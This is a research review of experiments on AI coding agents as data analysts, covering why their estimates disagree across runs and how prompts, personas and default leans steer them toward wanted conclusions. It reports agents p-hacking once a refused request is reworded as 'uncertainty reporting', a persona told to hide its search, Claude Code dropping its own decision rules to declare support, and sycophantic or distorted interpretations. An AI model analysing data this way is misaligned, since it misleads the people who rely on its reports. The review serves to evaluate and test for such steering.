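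Gao and Xiao later conclude that much of the dispersion comes from differences between models, but their figures support this only for the quoted spread. The choice of model explains 45% of the variance for the quoted spread, 13% for market efficiency, and less than 9% for realized spread, volume and price impact. The Sonnet agents split evenly between dollar and share volume, so much of the disagreement over volume arose within a single model.

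The mix of models also affects the measured spread. Among the Opus agents, 80% chose dollar volume. In an all-Opus group, the 20% that chose share volume would fall outside the middle half of the results, so the IQR would drop from nearly 11 points to probably less than one. One agent in five would still report that volume had fallen, so an evaluator who uses the IQR should also state how many agents chose each option.

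Gao and Xiao ran the first round again with 35 agents from OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 34 chose share volume, and the IQR was only 1.7 points. The one that chose dollar volume found growth of 5.8%, close to the Claude result. A client who wanted to know whether trading had grown would very likely get an estimate showing a decline from Codex and one showing growth from Opus. The two companies' agents agreed closely when the question was precise. For the quoted spread, the median estimate from both was a fall of 6.2% a year.

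All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a trend line with ordinary least squares, the standard regression method. In the study by Menkveld and colleagues, 58% of the human teams instead averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. The instructions may have contributed to the agents' agreement, because they called for an average yearly change and gave a linear decline as an example. The two experiments also used different markets and shared only the question about efficiency, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

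### Peer review and imitation

In the second round, two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, scored each report and wrote comments, and the agents revised their work. Between the first and second rounds, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point. But the changes had no common direction, and the spread stayed almost the same.

In the third round, every agent received the five reports with the highest review scores and could revise again. The IQRs over the three rounds were:

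| Feature | Independent work | After peer review | After reading the top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Gao and Xiao's headline figure, an 80–99% fall in spread, describes the groups of agents that used the same measure and converged. Across all agents, the spread fell by that much for only two of the six features, and it grew for two others. For volatility, 96% of the agents gave the unusual years 2020 and 2022 their own terms in the model after reading the top reports, up from 1% before. The new terms affected logarithms and raw values differently, so the agents' results ended up further apart.

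The agents' switches between measures of trading volume suggest that they were copying. Two of the top reports used share volume, two used dollar volume, and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that started with dollar volume, 78 switched to share volume, while 41 of the 60 that started with share volume switched to dollar volume. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for either measure, most of the switches would have been in one direction.

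Agreement between analysts is evidence when they reach it separately, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake by chance. Here 150 agents read the same five reports, so their agreement is about as strong as the evidence in those five reports. The agents learned which analyses the AI reviewers had rated highly, but nothing new about the market. The reviewers' preferences may themselves be a habit of the model, since an Opus reviewer might favour the variance ratio because Opus agents do. Gao and Xiao raise this possibility but did not test it.

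Some of the switching may have been reasonable, since an analyst who reads about a better method should adopt it. For price impact, four of the five top reports measured the effect of individual trades, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used a different measure, the Amihud ratio, switched to this one. The experiment cannot fully separate persuasion from copying, because every agent saw the same reports. Giving different agents different reports, including some with a known flaw, would help show whether they copy the flaw. The same doubt applies to the human teams. The spread of their results fell by 47% over four stages, during which they also read the highest-rated papers.

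### GPT-5.2 against 164 human teams

*AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compares AI analysts with people more directly, by reusing the data and hypotheses of the original finance study. The data cover 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large euro-area companies, and some of the hypotheses concern clients, the investors for whom brokers trade. Huang and colleagues did 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Because the data were confidential, the model received only a description of them. It wrote code, which the researchers' system ran locally, and fixed the code if it failed. Unlike Gao and Xiao's agents, it could not look at the data and reconsider its approach.

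The table gives yearly changes in per cent, with the AI result first and the human result second. The last column is the width of the middle 80% of estimates, which includes more of the tails than the IQR.

| Hypothesis about | Median | IQR | Middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | 7.5 / 27.3 |
| Realized spread | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | 25.7 / 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 3.7 |
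| Clients' realized spread | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 16.2 / 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 120.2 / 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 248.5 |

Huang and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two distributions for every hypothesis except the one about the realized spread. Their summary that the AI results are much less dispersed holds mainly for the tails in these estimates. The AI's interquartile range is clearly smaller for three hypotheses, the same for one and larger for two. The medians differ by no more than about one percentage point for any hypothesis.

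A second comparison gives stronger evidence that the AI's estimates spread less than the humans'. Huang and colleagues matched every analysis to the nearest path on a shared grid of options and recomputed the estimates. On this grid, the AI's IQR is smaller than the humans' for all six hypotheses, and the medians for market efficiency move apart, to 3.5 for the AI and −4.8 for the humans. For market orders, the AI's IQR falls to zero, so the very wide spread in its original estimates must have come mostly from something the grid does not record, perhaps coding errors or mixed-up units, which are not defensible differences in judgement.

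The AI results varied less because the runs made the same choices. On market efficiency, all 158 runs fitted a linear trend, compared with only 36% of the human teams. No run trimmed or capped outliers, although 34% of the teams did, and only two runs sampled the data daily, compared with 32% of the teams. A model without access to the data has little chance to detect outliers, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because 85% of Gao and Xiao's agents also left outliers unchanged despite having the full data.

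Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a systematic departure from the distribution of human results, because they treat human practice as accepted practice. They acknowledge that some human choices are questionable and take no position on whether an AI "error" is wrong. Their best example is the averaging of relative changes. A value that goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100 has not changed overall, but its relative changes of +100% and −50% average +25%. Such averages can mislead badly when an analyst compounds them from days to a year. In the recomputed human results for market efficiency, a tenth of the estimates lie below −13,000% a year. GPT-5.2 never used this method, so it avoided the problem. In a blog post also called *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld calls this departure from human practice a benevolent error and concedes that the human standard "can be debated".

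In discussion slides on *AI "Errors"*, O'Donovan (2026) proposes keeping the word "error" for clear mistakes, such as wrong units or an invalid estimand, and calling other differences "divergences". He argues that without a known right answer, a gap between AI and human results could come from the AI, the humans or a vague question.

O'Donovan's other main objection is that the human spread comes from 164 different teams, while the AI spread comes from one model run 158 times. He compares the repeated runs to a single judge who gives different sentences on different days. Different judges would probably vary more, so the study's design may explain some of the difference in spread. Huang and colleagues did try three other OpenAI models, which made similar choices, but models from one company may well have similar tendencies. O'Donovan also wonders whether the prompt is the problem, since a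 checklist that mentioned outliers and sampling frequency might remove much of the gap.

Results from sociology are similarly mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) ran Claude Code 20 times on immigration data that 73 human teams had already analysed, and reports that the distribution of its results closely matched the human one for some outcomes and was narrower for others.

### Repeated runs on a simpler task

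AI analysts also disagree on tasks that don't involve abstract concepts like market efficiency. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a job that a junior analyst might do. The models had to merge a Canadian province's records of government appointments, identify the reappointments, calculate yearly rates for each organisation, fit a regression and draw a chart. Cui and Alexander ran each model ten times with each combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, which control the randomness in a model's choice of words, for a total of 480 attempts.

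Runs with identical settings often gave different results, even at temperature zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander link to choices in preparing the data. For example, when two records had the same date, the way the code sorted them determined which one counted as the first appointment. The code also differed in how it treated records with no organisation listed, which changed the observations in the regression. The slopes varied in size and sign. Most runs found no significant relationship, in line with a human analyst's result, but a few would have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

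These are forks, but the models probably did not treat them as decisions. A sorting rule can be a side effect of whichever command the model happened to write. Cui and Alexander compared the runs with one human analysis and note that a different answer is not necessarily wrong. However, nearly all the reappointment rates that differed from the human's were lower, which suggests a common cause more than scattered differences of opinion.

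Cui and Alexander had the models write code without letting them improve it, so the results may not carry over to agents that inspect and correct their own work. But according to Gao and Xiao, Bertran and colleagues (2026) also traced the spread among AI analysts to identifiable choices.

### Economists and the human median

AI systems and human economists generally obtained similar median estimates in a study by Serafin Grundl of the US Federal Reserve, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). Grundl reports "substantial dispersion" among runs of the AI systems and says that the human distributions have wider tails. This is more cautious than reports, traceable to his paper, that Claude Code and Codex agents land near the human median in economics with far less spread.

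Two sets of results can have a similar spread in the middle even if one has wider tails. In the finance data, the human and AI estimates of clients' realized spread had the same interquartile range, but the middle 80% of the human estimates was much wider. "Fewer extreme results" would be a fairer summary of Grundl's finding than "far less spread".

*When AI Beats Economists* (2026), a post by RM Compare, a company that sells assessment software, describes the study's design. Grundl compared AI agents with 146 human teams on one question: how eligibility for DACA, a US programme for immigrants who arrived as children, affects full-time employment. The three tasks left progressively less freedom, from an open choice of design to a prepared dataset with a tightly specified method. Repeated runs of the same model sometimes gave effects with opposite signs. Once Grundl prescribed the framework,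 the agents built very similar datasets and their estimates became closer.

Grundl also had three AI models rank the submissions, and all three put the human teams last on average. One reviewer, Opus 4.6, ranked Claude Code's submissions below those of both Codex models, so a bias toward one's own model does not explain the order. But the reviewers could share a bias toward the way AI models write and code, and their ranking is not evidence that the AI estimates were more accurate.

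### How much one run, or a hundred, can tell an evaluator

The result of a single run can depend on chance. On trading volume, an evaluator who picked one of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents at random had a 60% chance of getting growth and a 40% chance of getting a decline. More runs are cheap, at a median of about $3 each in the first round of that experiment. If a model chooses an option a fifth of the time, ten runs have an 89% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

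As with human results, the runs need sorting by estimand before their results are averaged. Averaging the 90 agents that measured dollar volume with the 60 that measured share volume would give growth of about 1.8% a year, which isn't an estimate of growth in either one.

Extra runs of the same model also add less and less. If a share ρ of the variance is common to all runs of a model, the average of n runs is about as informative as the average of

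n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent analysts. Suppose that ρ is 0.45, the share of the variance that the model explained for the quoted spread. Then 10 runs are worth about two independent analysts, and so are 100, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.2. With the 0.085 that Gao and Xiao found for trading volume, the ceiling is about 12. These are rough figures, since they come from only two models, both made by Anthropic. They support Cui and Alexander's advice to use models from at least two providers.

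Even that won't reveal an option that every model ignores. Gao and Xiao suggest that AI dispersion is a lower bound on human dispersion, with people disagreeing wherever AI agents do and at other forks too. This is plausible for forks like the choice between dollar and share volume. It fails for market orders in the GPT-5.2 experiment, where the AI estimates were far more dispersed than the human ones. In practice, wide AI dispersion is a good reason to examine the question and the code, but agreement among AI analysts is a poor reason to trust their answer.

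A developer could remove the dispersion in the trading volume results by training a model to always count shares, which the Codex agents almost always did anyway. The answers would then be consistent, but a reader who cared about dollar volume would never learn that it trended the other way. To catch such omissions, an evaluator needs a list of options from outside the models under test, such as from human teams or the published literature, and should check which of them no run took.

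## How an AI analyst can be steered toward a wanted conclusion

In the experiments above, AI analysts disagreed without anyone asking them for a particular answer. People who commission an analysis often hope for one, though, and an agent with many defensible specifications to choose from can usually find one that suits them. Steering is anything in the instructions, the setting or the agent itself that pushes the analysis toward a particular conclusion. It has four main sources:

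- An order tells the agent to find support for the hypothesis.
- A hint gives away which answer the user expects or would like, without asking for it.
- An assigned belief comes from a persona, a prompt that gives the agent a prior opinion or a research attitude.
- A default lean comes from the model itself and is there even when the prompt is neutral.

Real prompts often mix orders, hints and the analyst's default lean, but these need different tests. A user who orders a conclusion knows they are doing so, a user who hints at one may not, and nobody chose the default lean. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes a related distinction between an analyst's intelligence, the ability to apply good methods, and its integrity, sticking to those methods under pressure. Benchmarks with fixed answers measure only intelligence.

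### Orders to find support

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave the two coding agents data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Over 640 sessions, they used prompts with two framings of the research and four levels of pressure for a significant result. With two agents and four datasets, this makes 64 combinations, or ten sessions for each if they divided the sessions evenly.

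According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused a direct request for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented a search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, they complied and worked systematically through many specifications. Their estimates grew more where the research design left more room for choice.

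The reworded request is hard to refuse because it resembles good practice. In a multiverse analysis, an analyst also looks for the largest and smallest defensible estimates, and can properly report the largest as the upper end of a range. Presenting that estimate as the main finding is p-hacking. An agent that refused all such requests would be useless for checking robustness, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of whether it can be trusted.

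Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They crossed three datasets, four models (two Claude and two Qwen) and five personas in 4,946 runs. The first dataset was the football data. The second came from a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down. The third came from US election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

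Each prompt specified the estimand, which for football was the adjusted difference in red-card risk between dark- and light-skinned players. This removed much of the vagueness that critics blame for the disagreement among the human teams that studied the football data, but the agents still disagreed. In the election data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many covariates they included, which regression they used, how they calculated standard errors and how they pooled the survey years.

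Estimates vary less when the instructions fix more than the estimand. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents one human team's documented specification for the football analysis and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. These agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

The five personas differed as follows:

- The standard persona is an expert statistician who values rigour and transparency.
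- The negative persona suspects that the hypothesis is false and expects to disconfirm it.
- The positive persona is already convinced that the hypothesis is true, but has to stay transparent about how strong the evidence is.
- The confirmation-seeking persona has to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence, use one-sided tests and present the most supportive specification as the main result.
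- The strong confirmation-seeking persona also has to keep the nature of this exercise out of its report. Its prompt adds, in capitals, that maximising the evidence for the hypothesis is the goal and that the user doesn't care how.

The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming trial. The difference appeared in all four models. A separate AI model, the auditor, reviewed each run for methodological faults. It rejected more than half of the runs by the two confirmation-seeking personas and just over a fifth of the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

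These gaps show what a determined user can get from an agent. They are less informative about ordinary use, because the confirmation-seeking prompt replaces the standard instructions with something close to a manual for p-hacking, and its results are compared with those of a persona that leans the other way. The gap between the negative and positive personas was modest, and it is closer to what a hopeful or doubtful user might produce by accident.

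The largest gap came from the randomised trial, which is surprising because experiments usually leave an analyst fewer choices than surveys do. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap depends on the strength of the underlying effect. If an effect lies near the threshold for significance, a small shift in the estimate is enough to change the verdict, even in a study whose estimates are hard to move.

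### Moving the verdict without moving the estimates

In the immigration experiment in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues separated the design of an analysis, meaning the choices that produce its estimates, from the step that turns the estimates into a verdict. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt. In another 20 runs of each, they told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

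| Agent and prompt | Average share of estimates that were negative and significant | Runs that concluded "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the share of its verdicts expressing support rose from 10% to 90%. An evaluator who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that the order had almost no effect.

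The estimates in the table cover every model that an agent fitted, including those it didn't rely on in its conclusion. The instruction was to select among results, so its main effect was probably on which results the agents chose, and an average over all models cannot show that. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the numbers a reader would notice stayed the same. It does show that Claude Code could comply without finding many new results, because its ordinary runs already contained some that supported the hypothesis.

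Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six outcomes had to show a negative and significant effect. When the prompt ordered it to select support, only eight plans did. At least ten of the 12 runs without such a rule concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

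This explanation accounts for only part of the change. The number of runs that stated a rule fell by three, from 11 to eight, which cannot explain 16 additional verdicts of support. At least six of those eight runs must have declared support, since 18 runs did so in all, while none of the 11 did with the neutral prompt. The drop from ten to two in the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan is more telling. Claude Code seems mostly to have stopped applying its rules, including some that it had written down. In one run, it skipped the test that its own plan called for and relied on a looser count of results.

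The order had less effect on Codex, at least on its verdicts. The share of its estimates that were positive and significant, contradicting the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Steering would produce such a fall, although Alizadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the order did not steer Codex's choices. With only 20 runs per prompt, the fall may also be due to chance.

### Hints, and the difference between facts and tone

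Many users reveal what result they hope for, even though most don't tell an agent to p-hack. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Pepinsky (2026) describes several test cases in which Claude Code misread basic regression results in a provocative way and seemed to be guessing what he wanted to hear. He suspects that the wording of the prompt matters but calls this a hunch, and a few cases can't show whether Claude Code was flattering him or just making mistakes.

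The evidence from ordinary chat is better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was close to zero when users phrased a claim as a question, and 24 percentage points higher when they phrased it as a statement. This suggests that "Does immigration reduce support for welfare?" is a safer prompt than "I think immigration reduces support for welfare", although the wording may affect an agent that has to run code and read the output less than it affects a chatbot.

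A prompt that favours one conclusion can also make an agent look more accurate. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study, SocSci-Repro-Bench, in which Codex judged whether published results could be reproduced. A prompt that favoured confirmation raised its accuracy on reproducible results from 62.1% to 74.1%, but cut its detection of non-reproducible ones from 90% to 60%. If Codex confirmed every non-reproducible result it failed to detect, its false confirmations rose from 10% to 40% of those results. Overall accuracy could still rise on a benchmark made up mostly of reproducible results.

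The same agent may also keep the facts right and change how it presents them. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda tested this by giving a model a finished summary of statistical results to interpret. It ran no analysis of its own, so any change had to come from interpretation. They wrote four summaries:

- a genuine effect
- a confounded result, where an apparent difference vanishes after controlling for the length of the responses
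- an informative null, meaning a study large enough to show that there is little or no effect
- an underpowered null, meaning a study too small to tell whether there is an effect

Each summary came with one of four instructions. One was neutral, one asked for honesty, one asked the model to look only for reasons to discredit the findings, and one asked it to search persistently for any sign of significance. Neither of the last two told the model to say anything false. Thirty runs of each of the 16 combinations produced 480 responses. A second AI model, which had the correct interpretation, judged shifts in the factual conclusion and in tone separately.

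| Summary | Facts shifted when asked to discredit | Tone shifted when asked to discredit | Facts shifted when asked for significance | Tone shifted when asked for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
| Confounded result | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
| Informative null | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Underpowered null | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

With the neutral and honest instructions, facts shifted in at most 13% of responses and tone in at most 10%.

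Balani and Panda say that nearly all the factual errors occurred when the model had to discredit a genuine effect or find significance in an underpowered null. Those two combinations contain 59 of the 88 errors. The 70% cell in the bottom row adds another 21, so the errors are more widespread than their summary suggests. The model was prone to errors about a small, inconclusive study when pushed in either direction.

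The model did not always err in the direction the user wanted. When it searched the underpowered study for significance, it mostly declined to claim an effect and pointed out the small sample. But it called the result a credible null, which the study could not support either. A grader who looks only for flattery would miss this error.

The informative null is the clearest case of a change in tone alone. When asked for significance, the model never got the facts wrong, but its tone shifted in 90% of responses. Few of these shifts can have made the result sound more positive than the data supported, because in a separate check the judge found only 5 such responses among all 480. In other combinations the scores for facts and tone overlap, because the judge could mark a response as having shifted in both facts and "only" tone.

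No instruction led to a factual distortion of the confounded result, and Balani and Panda conclude that a confound in the data blocks such distortion. Their materials may partly explain this. They used a single summary for each type of result, and all four groups of tasks in the confounded study carried a flag showing that the effect had not survived the check. An agent that has to discover a confound for itself would not have that flag.

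### Assigned beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent can be steered without being told to reach a particular conclusion. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, one of two opposed beliefs about each of four questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For the first two questions, the beliefs differed on the direction of the effect. For the other two, the agent was given either belief in an effect or doubt about it.

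Every agent was also told to analyse the data rigorously. Each belief had 20 agents, for a total of 160 runs. The results cover the 137 runs whose final analysis passed a separate review for major errors.

Agents with opposed beliefs about immigration reached clearly different estimates of how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' average estimate was 2.0 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents' average. The corresponding gap was 2.8 points among 42 human teams that had analysed data from the same survey programme, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. Agents with opposed beliefs also differed in the expected direction on the other three questions.

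The 72% figure is less exact than it seems, because the human gap is in dispute. Miao and colleagues also sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, and labelled the strong believers anti-immigration, although a researcher can hold that belief and still favour open borders. The agents' personas, in contrast, stated both a belief about the evidence and a political opinion. It is safer to conclude that the two gaps are similar in size.

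The two groups of agents differed by 5.7 in their Z-statistics, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about ±2 is statistically significant. Since the gap in the estimates was no larger than the human one, the agents must have tended to report specifications with much smaller standard errors. A reader would therefore see two confident reports that contradict each other, whereas the human teams more often produced two uncertain ones.

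### How the gap grows

Miao and colleagues could follow the gap as it developed because they had each agent's full record, whereas a human team usually leaves only its final analysis.

Each agent worked in ten rounds. In the first, it designed and fitted ten statistical models. In each later round, it reviewed its earlier results and explained what it would change, then fitted ten new models. Its instructions were to vary seven things, including the outcome, the measure of exposure, the sample and the covariates. After the tenth round, it had to choose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

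If Gₖ is the difference between the average estimates of the two opposed groups in round k, the final gap has three parts:

final gap = G₁ + (G₁₀ − G₁) + (final gap − G₁₀)

The first part, G₁, was close to zero for all four questions, so agents with opposite beliefs began with nearly the same results. The second part, which measures exploration, grew steadily as the agents moved toward different specifications. The third part measures selection, and on every question the models the agents chose fitted their beliefs better than the average model from the last round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially.

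In the immigration data, the most important choice was whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (yearly migration). Both measures are defensible, but stocks usually gave negative estimates and flows positive ones. The odds that a model used flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across all the options that Miao and colleagues recorded, the pro-immigration agents tended to favour those that gave more positive results.

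The agents' notes suggest how this happens. Two agents with opposite beliefs fitted a simple regression and got similar, slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to control for them.

That is a sensible objection, and controlling for stable differences between countries made a positive result somewhat less likely across the agents' models. The bias may therefore lie in the agent's decision to keep looking, which it had reason to do only after an unwelcome result, rather than in the step it took next. Over ten rounds, this could produce a large gap even if the agent could justify each step. However, two sets of notes are only an illustration, and an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its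 choices.

The agents leaned toward their beliefs but did not simply report the most extreme result available. The middle 95% of estimates across all the agents' immigration models spans about 4 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point if the estimates follow a bell curve. The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Two agents with opposing beliefs that each reported the most favourable of 100 models would therefore end up about 5 points apart, but Miao and colleagues observed a gap of 2 points. This calculation is rough because one agent's models are not independent.

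### The control with no true effect

One objection is that one group of agents may have been right. If immigration does reduce support for welfare, the anti-immigration agents may have found the effect while the others explained it away. The agents' beliefs would still have influenced the result, but only one group would have reached the wrong conclusion.

To remove this possibility, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, so one country's figures might be assigned to another country in another decade. They left people's answers about welfare and the other information about each country in place. On average, shuffling breaks any link between immigration and support for welfare, but the agent still has realistic data and all the same choices.

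The opposed agents still reached opposed results, with a gap of 0.8 points. A single shuffle can create a link by chance, but both groups worked with the same shuffled data, so the gap between them had to come from their choices.

In the shuffled data, the gap was 40% as large as in the real data. In the real data, stocks and flows give systematically different results, so an agent has more to choose from. Shuffling removes most of these differences and leaves mainly noise, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of the original gap was bias and the rest was truth.

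### Why beliefs mattered in one experiment and not in the others

Bertran and colleagues found that belief alone had only a modest effect, which appears to conflict with Miao and colleagues' findings. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a belief, by telling Claude Code and Codex that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate of both agents barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

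| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fitted in each run | Up to the agent | 100, in ten rounds | About 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex with the neutral prompt |
| Reminder of the belief | None | Before every round | None |
| What the researchers compared | Verdict and p-value of the main analysis | One model chosen from 100 | Average of all models, and the verdict |
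| Effect of belief | Modest | Large | None detected |

The obvious explanation is that Miao and colleagues gave their agents more room to search. Their first round showed almost no gap, which supports this. If Miao and colleagues had stopped there, they would have found that beliefs hardly matter. Bertran and colleagues let their agents iterate but required dozens of models only from personas seeking confirmation, and those personas did shift the results.

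However, the freedom to try many models is not enough by itself to steer an AI analyst toward a wanted conclusion. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, and its average estimate did not follow the assigned belief. In contrast, the gap between Miao and colleagues' agents was already growing by the fifth or sixth round, when they had fitted about as many models.

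Part of the remaining difference comes from how the results were measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which hides any selection among them. Selection could still have affected the verdicts, and Claude Code's verdicts of support rose from two to five out of 20. The uncertainty interval for this rise of 15 percentage points runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of 38, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect.

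The agents of Miao and colleagues also explored different models, which measurement doesn't explain but their prompts may. Each round began with "Recall your perspective on this research question", and the prompt for the pro-immigration persona told the agent to approach empirical analysis from its perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. These instructions gave the agent a belief and also told it to use that belief. Bertran and colleagues instead told the agent with the positive persona to keep to sound practice and be open about how strong the confirmation was.

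Two other explanations are weaker. One is that Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand, which leaves fewer choices. But when Miao and colleagues also fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration, a gap between the opposed agents remained. The other is that Miao and colleagues' result depends on one company's model, but it also held when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4.

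The evidence suggests that a belief given to an agent has little effect on a single analysis and a larger effect when the agent searches repeatedly, is reminded of the belief and has to pick one result. None of the three experiments varied these conditions separately, so the roles of search and reminders remain uncertain. A direct test would give agents the same belief and compare one round with ten, runs with and without the reminder, and reporting one model with summarizing them all. The combined setting is still realistic, since a researcher who works with an agent for an afternoon will probably repeat their view more than once and then publish one main result.

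### Leans that are present by default

An agent can also favour a conclusion when nobody has given it a belief. In the football data and the programming trial, Bertran and colleagues found that different models with the same persona sometimes declared support at very different rates. A user who chooses a model for its price may therefore also be affecting which conclusion the analysis reaches.

An AI analyst's results can lean toward one conclusion because of the methods it chooses. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's estimates under a neutral prompt were negative and significant 19.3% of the time and positive and significant only 3.8% of the time. The figures for a sample of 20 human teams were nearly balanced, at 22.1% and 19.4%. Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the stock and the flow of immigrants in the same model, which none of the 342 models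 from those human teams did. This difference may have contributed to the imbalance, though nobody tested it.

Claude Code's verdicts showed no such lean. Two of its 20 runs declared support, about the same share as among the human teams (8 of 72). The lean would matter more to a user who asked for a single estimate.

An agent can also lean toward a conclusion by default because it remembers the published answer, which works like a hint even if the prompt contains none. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled the football study's published findings instead of analysing the data.

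### Tests for steering

An evaluator can detect most of these influences without knowing the right answer, by changing something that should not affect the conclusion and checking whether the conclusion changes.

To test whether framing changes the result, the evaluator runs the agent many times on the same dataset with each of three prompts, one neutral, one favoring the hypothesis and one opposing it. The prompts should differ in as few words as possible. Each kind of steering would have its own set of prompts, including a hint, a stated belief, an order and the request for "uncertainty reporting" that got past the agents' refusals. The evaluator then compares the estimates, verdicts and wording separately, because each can change without the others.

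Small tests will miss many real differences between framings. If about half of the runs declare support, 20 runs per framing give a margin of error of about ±31 percentage points on the difference between two framings. With 100 runs per framing, the margin is about ±14 points. A run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues cost about $1.68, so the 200 runs in the larger test would cost around $340.

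The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure. If a user asks for the strongest case for a hypothesis and the agent provides it with that label, it has done its job without misleading anyone. The agent fails if someone who reads only the report would mistake that case for a balanced one. The strong confirmation-seeking persona tests this well because its prompt includes a request for concealment.

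**Data with no effect.** An evaluator can measure a model's default lean by giving it shuffled data and a neutral prompt. The true effect in shuffled data is zero on average, so the mean estimate over many shuffles measures the lean. Comparing opposed framings cannot reveal it. If the lean adds b to every estimate, and one framing adds s while the other subtracts it, the difference between the two estimates is (b + s) − (b − s) = 2s, which does not depend on b.

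The evaluator should shuffle the data at the level at which the exposure varies. Immigration figures belong to a country in a given year, so shuffling them among individual respondents would create a pattern that no real dataset has. The evaluator also needs many shuffled datasets, because any one of them may contain a link by chance. An agent that fits one planned model and uses a valid two-sided test at the 5% level should find a significant effect in the predicted direction in about 2.5% of them. A much higher rate suggests that the agent searched for a significant result or that its standard errors are too small.

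An agent could pass this test by never finding anything, so the evaluator also needs data with a known effect, such as shuffled data with an effect added. Balani and Panda's model explained away a real effect in 97% of its responses when it had to discredit the findings, and a test using only null results would not have detected this.

An evaluator with a log of every model the agent fitted can calculate the share of those models whose results were less favourable to the hypothesis than the result it reported. A share of 0.95 means that the agent reported one of its most favourable results.

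A high share under one framing proves little, because the agent may have had a good methodological reason for its choice. Comparing the share between framings is more informative. An agent that chooses a model on principle will choose it under either framing, so the share should stay about the same. If the share is high when the prompt favours the hypothesis and low when it opposes it, the agent is selecting by result. The evaluator should also compare the average result of all the explored models between framings, because an agent that explored only favourable models can report a typical result from that biased set.

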